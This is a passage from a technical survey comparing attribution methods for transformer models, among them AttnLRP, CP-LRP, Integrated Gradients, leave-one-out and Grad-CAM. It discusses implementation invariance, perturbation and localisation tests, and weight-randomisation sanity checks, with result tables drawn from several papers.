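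In Mamba, it is hard to automate the choice of relevance rule for each multiplication. MambaLRP treats $\bar B_t$ as a constant where $\bar B_t$ multiplies $x_t$, but splits relevance equally between the two branches of the gate. Both operations can appear as multiplications in PyTorch's graph, where a tool with a single multiplication rule would treat them alike. DynamicLRP has rules for all 3,421 operations in Mamba-130M, but Lee and colleagues' main accuracy comparison omits the model, so the comparison does not show how much the choice of rule matters.

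A newer package, *autoLRP* (2026), partly addresses the problem by using context. According to its PyPI page, it labels certain operations before propagating relevance, for example by identifying which factor in an attention product holds the softmax weights. CP-LRP needs these labels because it treats weights and values differently. The package also works on PyTorch's graph and needs no changes to the model. The user still chooses between CP-LRP, AttnLRP and a uniform rule, and the program reports an error if an operation has no rule.

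Applying rules to elementary operations also makes the result depend on how someone wrote the program. Suppose a model computes $2 \times 3 \times 4 = 24$ and the tool splits the relevance of each product equally between its two factors. If the program multiplies 2 by 3 first, the three factors receive 6, 6 and 12. If it multiplies 3 by 4 first, they receive 12, 6 and 6. *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* raises this objection against AttnLRP, but it is stronger against an automatic tool, because nobody reviews the order of the factors before the rules run.

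## Tests that set the rival methods against each other

Most of the scores so far come from papers that introduced one of the methods being compared, and the new method usually scored best. Fewer researchers have compared the methods without proposing one of their own. *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers*, by Weiqiu You and colleagues, is one such study and is also the source of the objection about the order of multiplication.

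### One function, two explanations

Sundararajan and colleagues argued in 2017 that two networks should get the same attributions if they give the same output for every input. They called this requirement implementation invariance.

To prove that AttnLRP's rule for products violates it, You and colleagues use the function $y = x_1x_2x_3$. Equal splitting gives half of the relevance to whichever single factor the program multiplies last:

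$$(x_1x_2)x_3:\ \left(\tfrac{y}{4},\tfrac{y}{4},\tfrac{y}{2}\right), \qquad x_1(x_2x_3):\ \left(\tfrac{y}{2},\tfrac{y}{4},\tfrac{y}{4}\right)$$

In the earlier example of $2 \times 3 \times 4$, regrouping the factors swapped the scores of the first and last. Leave-one-out gives each input 24 under either grouping, because setting any of them to zero makes the output zero. These scores add up to 72, three times the output, so a method that conserves relevance cannot reproduce them. Such a method could still score the inputs equally, as Integrated Gradients does with a baseline of zeros, giving 8 to each regardless of how the program groups them.

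The researchers then looked for the same effect in a trained network. Without a softmax, attention is the product $QK^\top V$, which a program can compute as $(QK^\top)V$ or $Q(K^\top V)$. AttnLRP assigns half of the relevance to the values in the first case and half to the queries in the second. The researchers built both versions with the same weights and trained them on 14 × 14 pixel images of handwritten digits, reaching 85% accuracy. AttnLRP's maps for the two versions had a correlation of only 0.79, although the networks compute the same function. The maps' correlations with leave-one-out were 0.07 and −0.07.

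Integrated Gradients gave identical maps for both versions, but their correlation with leave-one-out was −0.37, so implementation invariance does not guarantee agreement with leave-one-out. These correlations need some caution because the researchers divided each map by its sum before comparing it, which reverses every sign in the map if the sum is negative. Standard attention also has a softmax between the two products, which prevents this regrouping, so the experiment doesn't show how large the problem is in an ordinary transformer.

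### CP-LRP and AttnLRP against leave-one-out

The study's main experiment uses BERT models that classify film reviews, with single sentences from SST and longer texts from IMDB. For leave-one-out, the researchers masked one token at a time and recorded the change in the logit of the predicted class. They also ran perturbation tests, for which the table's "gap" is the result of removing the lowest-scoring tokens first minus the result of removing the highest-scoring first, so a larger gap is better.

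| Method | SST, correlation with leave-one-out | SST, gap | IMDB, correlation with leave-one-out | IMDB, gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients | −0.05 | 0.12 | 0.00 | −0.72 |
| Attention rollout | 0.08 | 0.35 | 0.04 | 1.47 |
| AttnLRP | 0.22 | 0.83 | 0.25 | 6.36 |
| CP-LRP | 0.52 | 0.79 | 0.26 | 6.75 |
| Leave-one-out | 1.00 | 0.78 | 1.00 | 3.14 |

CP-LRP agrees with leave-one-out much better than AttnLRP does on SST, but the two are almost equal on IMDB. In the paper's insertion and deletion tests, AttnLRP has the larger gap on SST, by 0.04, and CP-LRP has the larger gap on IMDB. The paper describes CP-LRP as behind AttnLRP on these tests, but that is true only for SST.

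The researchers switched from AttnLRP's treatment of attention to CP-LRP's in selected layers to find out which layers matter. Switching late layers helped on SST but not on IMDB. On SST, switching the last six of BERT's twelve layers raised the correlation from 0.22 to 0.55, slightly above the result for switching all twelve. Switching the first six raised it only to 0.29. The best single layer to switch was the tenth, which raised the correlation to 0.32. On IMDB, switching middle layers raised the correlation from 0.25 to at most 0.30, and switching only the last three lowered it to 0.21.

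The same experiment shows that the perturbation results are fragile. On SST, CP-LRP had a gap of 0.79 when it covered all twelve layers and 0.98 when the first layer kept AttnLRP's rules. Changing one layer therefore made a difference of 0.19, far more than the 0.04 between the two complete methods.

The researchers conclude that the softmax rule is a major source of error. But switching to CP-LRP also ends the equal split of relevance between attention weights and values, so the experiment cannot separate the effects of the two changes. One of their explanations is that relevance spreads evenly over the inputs when all the attention scores are near zero. This fits AttnLRP poorly, because its softmax rule multiplies by the score and so passes on almost nothing in that case.

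### What leave-one-out can miss

In the attention head from the earlier examples, the two tokens have values of 5 and 0 and attention weights of 0.88 and 0.12, so the output is 4.40. Masking the first token shifts all the weight to the second, and the output falls to 0. Leave-one-out therefore gives the first token 4.40, as CP-LRP does, while AttnLRP gives it 2.46.

Now suppose both values are 5. The output is 5, and masking either token leaves it at 5. Leave-one-out gives both tokens 0, although together they supply the whole output. CP-LRP gives them 4.40 and 0.60. The methods disagree here because the tokens are redundant, and it would be odd to count that as an error by CP-LRP.

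The IMDB results suggest that redundancy matters in practice. Leave-one-out's gap there is 3.14, less than half that of either LRP method. A long negative review usually contains several negative words, so removing one may barely change the prediction even if removing all of them would reverse it. The comparison isn't perfectly even, because the IMDB perturbation tests removed blocks of 16 tokens while leave-one-out removed single tokens. Still, leave-one-out is a sensible standard for measuring what one word changes, though it is poorly suited to finding a group of words that matter together.

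Other direct comparisons found little difference between the two LRP methods. *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild* used a perturbation test on 60 language model failures and concluded that either method was adequate. AttnLRP averaged 1.7 tokens and CP-LRP 2.0. *Attribution-based diagnostics for single-cell foundation models* (2026) applied attribution to transformers that model gene activity. AttnLRP's rules scored higher than Integrated Gradients on all three models compared, with 1.283 against 1.160 on one and 5.140 against −1.576 on another. Replacing AttnLRP's attention rule with CP-LRP's in part of a further model hardly changed the ranking of genes, with correlations of 0.999 and 0.946.

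### A task with a known answer

Arras and colleagues tested the methods without removing words, using about 29,000 natural sentences in which a language model has to choose between a singular and a plural verb. They identified the verb's subject with a grammatical parser, then applied each method to the difference between the logits of the two verb forms. A method does well if it gives the subject a high score.

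The comparison also included ALTI-Logit, which splits the model's final token vector into contributions from each block. Like CP-LRP, it treats attention weights and normalisation as constants, but it doesn't trace the MLPs' contributions back to the input words. The table shows how often one of the two highest-scoring tokens belonged to the subject.

| Method | BERT-base | GPT-2 Small | GPT-2 XL | Llama 3.2 1B | Llama 3.2 3B |
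|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALTI-Logit | – | 0.867 | 0.885 | 0.690 | 0.614 |
| CP-LRP | 0.688 | 0.738 | 0.823 | 0.690 | 0.747 |
| AttnLRP | 0.775 | 0.705 | 0.779 | 0.884 | 0.885 |
| Gradient saliency | 0.775 | 0.592 | 0.579 | 0.283 | 0.275 |
| Gradient × Input | 0.292 | 0.262 | 0.321 | 0.365 | 0.377 |
| Random scores | 0.080 | 0.277 | 0.277 | 0.241 | 0.241 |

AttnLRP was clearly best on Llama but came third on GPT-2, behind ALTI-Logit and CP-LRP. Plain gradients did as well as AttnLRP on BERT-base but barely better than chance on Llama. The method a tester would recommend therefore depends on which model family they tested.

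Arras and colleagues could not explain the difference. The negative logits that can reverse AttnLRP's signs on GPT-2 are probably not the reason, because subtracting one verb form's logit from the other's cancels any shift that affects both equally.

An earlier version of this test wrongly treated the first subject in each sentence as the correct one, even when the verb belonged to another. With GPT-2 Small, ALTI-Logit scored about 0.60 on that version and 0.81 on the corrected one, using a measure based on the subject's rank. Even with correct answers, the test could penalize a map that accurately shows what the model used. In "these keys to the cabinet", for example, the word "these" also indicates a plural, and a model may use it.

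### What replaces a removed part

Perturbation tests have to replace the parts of an image they remove. If the replacement is black, removing part of a dark cat changes the picture little, while removing the snow behind it changes the picture a lot. If the replacement is a blurred copy, both keep roughly their original colour. *Learn to Rank* (2026) therefore averages its results for ViT-B/16 over black, mean-coloured and blurred replacements. Averaging makes the result less dependent on any one replacement, but it also hides cases where the replacements give different results.

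Whatever the replacement, the altered input may be unlike anything in the model's training data. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) addresses this in its definition of faithfulness, which requires that attribution scores predict the effects of changes to the input and that the model was trained on inputs with such changes. Under this definition, a masking test on a model that wasn't trained on masked text is invalid, even if the scores predict its results perfectly. Most of the tests above would fail the training requirement or meet it only in part.

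For language models, test results also depend on how much text remains. Some tests keep each token to a degree that depends on its score. A method that gives every token a high score then keeps most of the text, so the model still gives the same answer whether or not the ranking is good. *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (2026) rescales the scores so that every method keeps the same expected amount. Even with this correction, some methods find a small set of tokens that is enough for the answer, while others find a broad set whose removal destroys the answer.

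Faithfulness correlation, a common measure, removes random groups of pixels and compares each group's total attribution with the change in the model's output. The HiLRP paper found that this measure could not distinguish good methods from bad ones on modern vision transformers. Removing even an important region barely changes these models' output, so there is little change for the attributions to correlate with.

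Results can also change when only the pictures change. *Token Transformation Matters* (Wu, Duan and colleagues, 2024) introduced a method called TokenTM and also tested eight rivals. The table shows results for most of these rivals on DeiT, with ImageNet and CIFAR-10, a collection of small pictures in ten classes. The perturbation columns give the area under the accuracy curve for the predicted class, and the last column gives the overlap with object outlines.

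| Method | CIFAR-10, highest removed first (lower is better) | CIFAR-10, lowest removed first (higher is better) | ImageNet, highest removed first | ImageNet, lowest removed first | Outlines, mIoU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw attention | 47.17 | 58.46 | 25.44 | 48.70 | 36.36 |
| Attention rollout | 42.89 | 64.88 | 32.34 | 43.23 | 39.43 |
| Grad-CAM | 47.32 | 61.24 | 26.11 | 43.84 | 46.13 |
| LRP | 72.14 | 72.62 | 41.29 | 42.55 | 32.82 |
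| CP-LRP | 49.15 | 44.92 | 34.35 | 33.24 | 36.23 |
| Chefer and colleagues, CVPR method | 43.64 | 67.65 | 19.00 | 57.48 | 61.02 |
| Gradient-weighted attention | 37.77 | 71.67 | 15.88 | 57.53 | 61.56 |
| TokenTM | 37.14 | 74.90 | 15.75 | 58.12 | 64.22 |

Rollout does better than raw attention in both CIFAR-10 columns and worse in both ImageNet columns, although the type of model and the test are the same. On CIFAR-10, LRP ranks second when the lowest-scoring pixels are removed first, but the order of removal hardly affects its result, as was also true in Chefer and colleagues' tests.

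CP-LRP does even worse on both datasets, since removing its lowest-ranked pixels hurts slightly more than removing its highest-ranked ones. Yet it did well in Achtibat and colleagues' tests on ViT-B/16 when it used the gamma rule. Like "Grad-CAM", the name "CP-LRP" covers more than one procedure on vision transformers, and the choice of rule may explain much of the conflict between these results.

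TokenTM extends gradient-weighted attention by also measuring how much each layer changes the length of a token's vector and whether it changes the vector's direction. Wu and colleagues present this as the main idea, but it contributed little in their ablation on ViT-B. Combining the maps across layers raised the mIoU from 33.42 to 58.34, and adding the two measurements raised it only to 60.29.

### Whether the sign counts

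Most perturbation tests check the order of the scores and ignore whether a positive score marks evidence for the answer. Liu, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking Attention-Model Explainability through Faithfulness Violation Test*, checked the sign directly. They took the token with the largest score $w(x^*)$ in absolute value, removed it and measured the fall in the model's confidence, $\Delta C$. The map fails if the two have opposite signs:

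$$w(x^*)\cdot\Delta C < 0$$

If a word has the largest positive score but removing it makes the model more confident in its answer, the score has the wrong sign, because the word was evidence against the answer. Liu and colleagues tested nine methods on nine datasets and averaged the results over three ways of removing a token: deleting it, setting the attention to it to zero, or replacing it with a mask token or a vector of zeros.

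Every method failed on some inputs. Raw attention failed on about 40% of them with LXMERT, even though it did well on some of the usual perturbation tests. Results also depended heavily on the model. Integrated Gradients failed on 4% of inputs with one model and 23% with another. Failures generally became more common as models got deeper. To see what helps, Liu and colleagues multiplied attention weights by all or part of their gradients:

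| Score for each token | Yelp reviews | News topics | Questions about images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention weight | 31% | 28% | 40% |
| Attention × gradient | 2% | 3% | 6% |
| Attention × sign of gradient | 16% | 18% | 27% |
| Attention × absolute value of gradient | 15% | 7% | 25% |

They take this as evidence that a method must be able to give negative scores. The scores in the last row complicate that conclusion, because they are never negative yet fail less often than scores that use only the gradient's sign. The size of the gradient evidently helps pick a token that matters, and such a token more often supports the answer. This may be why Chefer and colleagues' gradient-weighted attention did comparatively well on the two transformers in the study, despite keeping only positive evidence. The other six model types were not transformers, so the percentages for reviews and news are weak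 evidence about transformers in particular.

A test can also be too strict about the signs of scores. One of Arras and colleagues' measures required a positive score for every token of the subject and a zero or negative score for every other token. Random signs got about 0.50 on this measure. Gradient × Input did best, with 0.50 to 0.61, while AttnLRP got between 0.33 and 0.41. Gradient saliency got only 0.04 on BERT because its scores are never negative, so it was right only about the subject's tokens. Arras and colleagues concluded that the measure's assumption was wrong, since words outside the subject can also support the right verb form.

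### Do outlines measure what the model used?

*Playing the Network Backward* provides the strongest evidence that localisation and faithfulness can conflict. Although it introduces its own method, its comparison is unusually careful. The researchers used the same validation images to tune every method that has settings, trying 2,021 configurations in total, then ran the chosen configurations once on 565 ImageNet test images with pixel-level outlines.

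In the Routing Game, two players trace paths from the output back towards the input. Each player chooses which of a neuron's inputs to visit next, and a negative weight passes the turn to the opponent. A pixel's attribution depends on how much traffic ends there under each player. With the default settings and a ReLU network, the method gives the same map as an older LRP rule that handles positive and negative contributions separately. A temperature setting controls how strongly the players favour the largest contributions.

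| Method on ViT-B/16 | Share of attribution inside the outline (higher is better) | Highest point inside the outline (higher is better) | Score while removing the top 20% (lower is better) | Sensitivity to small input changes (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LRP, gamma rule | 0.644 | 0.873 | 6.64 | 0.300 |
| AttnLRP | 0.644 | 0.855 | 6.43 | 0.456 |
| Chefer and colleagues, CVPR method | 0.615 | 0.878 | 7.60 | 1.062 |
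| Gradient-weighted attention | 0.533 | 0.743 | 7.62 | 0.525 |
| KernelSHAP | 0.565 | 0.961 | 7.50 | 0.897 |
| Routing Game, default | 0.509 | 0.724 | 6.97 | 0.166 |
| Routing Game, tuned for outlines | 0.711 | 0.825 | 7.48 | 0.729 |

Each column has a different winner. KernelSHAP leads the second column partly because it gives every pixel in a region the same score, and the test counts a success if even one pixel of its highest-scoring region lies inside the outline. When the researchers tested only one pixel sampled from that region, KernelSHAP fell behind another version of the Routing Game.

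The most informative comparison is between the last two rows, which use the same model. Tuning the game for outlines, mainly by lowering the temperature, raised the share of attribution on the object from 0.509 to 0.711, but it also made the map less faithful on the removal test and more than four times as sensitive to small changes in the picture. A map concentrated on the object can evidently leave out parts of the background that the model used.

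*Does Explainability Transfer?* (Nishankar, Pathirana and colleagues, 2026) compared 13 methods on eight convolutional and transformer models under the same conditions. Grad-CAM and its relative Grad-CAM++ did best on most models when scored against bounding boxes, which are coarser than object outlines. Tests with pixel-level masks showed that this was mostly because the box test was too easy to separate the methods. Attention rollout gave stable maps that located objects poorly, and rankings from convolutional networks did not reliably carry over to transformers. The HiLRP paper likewise found that each of 14 earlier methods failed on at least one family of models. On EfficientViT, Grad-CAM did worse than picking a random point.

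A map can highlight the background instead of the object even when the model works well. Schaffer, Manor and Michaeli (2026), in *The Explainability Illusion*, studied patch decoding, which applies the classifier's last layer to each patch token as if it were [CLS]. Researchers often read the result as a map of where the model detects the class. For each model, Schaffer and colleagues counted the pictures in which the object's patches had a higher average score than the background.

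This was true of 98.4% of pictures for a standard ViT-B/16 and 6.4% for one trained with sharpness-aware minimisation, a different optimisation method. For the three sizes of DeiT, from largest to smallest, it was 92.2%, 1.4% and 4.1%. All these classifiers are accurate. CLIP and its relatives were all inverted, with 22.5% at most. In experiments with small transformers and artificial images, changing only the random seed sometimes changed the result from aligned to inverted.

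Schaffer and colleagues also prove that one small transformer can implement the best possible classifier with aligned, inverted or uninformative patch maps. A simplified example shows how. Suppose an object patch holds 6 units of evidence for its class and two background patches hold 1 each. The model stores each number divided by $\alpha$, and attention adds them up and multiplies by $\alpha$, so [CLS] always receives 8. Each patch also receives this total and adds it to its stored number:

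$$\text{decoded score} = \frac{\text{evidence}}{\alpha} + 8$$

With $\alpha = 1$, the object patch scores 14 and the others 9. With $\alpha = -1$, the object patch scores −6 + 8 = 2 and the others −1 + 8 = 7. With $\alpha = 100$, all the scores are close to 8. The prediction is the same in all three cases, so training doesn't favor any of these versions.

The study did not test gradients or LRP, which trace how patches affect [CLS] and would reflect the change of sign in attention. But it is relevant to one version of Grad-CAM, which takes its weights from [CLS] and applies them to the patches. After the final LayerNorm, with a linear classifier, that version is the same as patch decoding without the bias and with negative scores removed, so it would highlight the background on an inverted model.

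### Randomising the weights

Another kind of test changes the model instead of the input. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) replaced a network's learned weights with random ones, layer by layer, starting from the output layer. A map that barely changes cannot be explaining what the model learned. Guided Backpropagation failed this test, although its maps look convincing. Adebayo and colleagues also proposed training a model on shuffled labels and checking whether its maps differ from those of a model trained on the correct labels.

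Several researchers have since run the first check on transformers. *Dynamic Accumulated Attention Map for Interpreting Evolution of Decision-Making in Vision Transformer* (2025) randomised the attention layers of DeiT-Small and found that its method's maps degraded badly. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) tested a transformer designed to be interpretable and found that the correlation between maps made before and after randomisation fell. Both papers were checking their own methods. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* points out that a map can depend on the weights and still be wrong, so passing the check is only weak evidence that a map is right.

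Failing is not conclusive either, because a method can fail for reasons other than ignoring the weights. Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, note that the original tests ignored the signs of the scores. Suppose randomisation changes a map from (3, −3, 0) to (−3, 3, 0). Every nonzero score has changed sign, but without signs the two maps are identical. Results also vary with the task and the model.

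*Playing the Network Backward* ran the randomisation check on ViT-B/16 with several methods. The default Routing Game's maps changed least, with an absolute rank correlation of 0.454 between the maps before and after full randomisation. The researchers accept this as a failure of the map. They also compared the paths behind the maps, which differed about as much as the paths from two entirely random networks. The images whose maps changed least were not the ones whose paths changed least, so two similar heatmaps can come from very different calculations.
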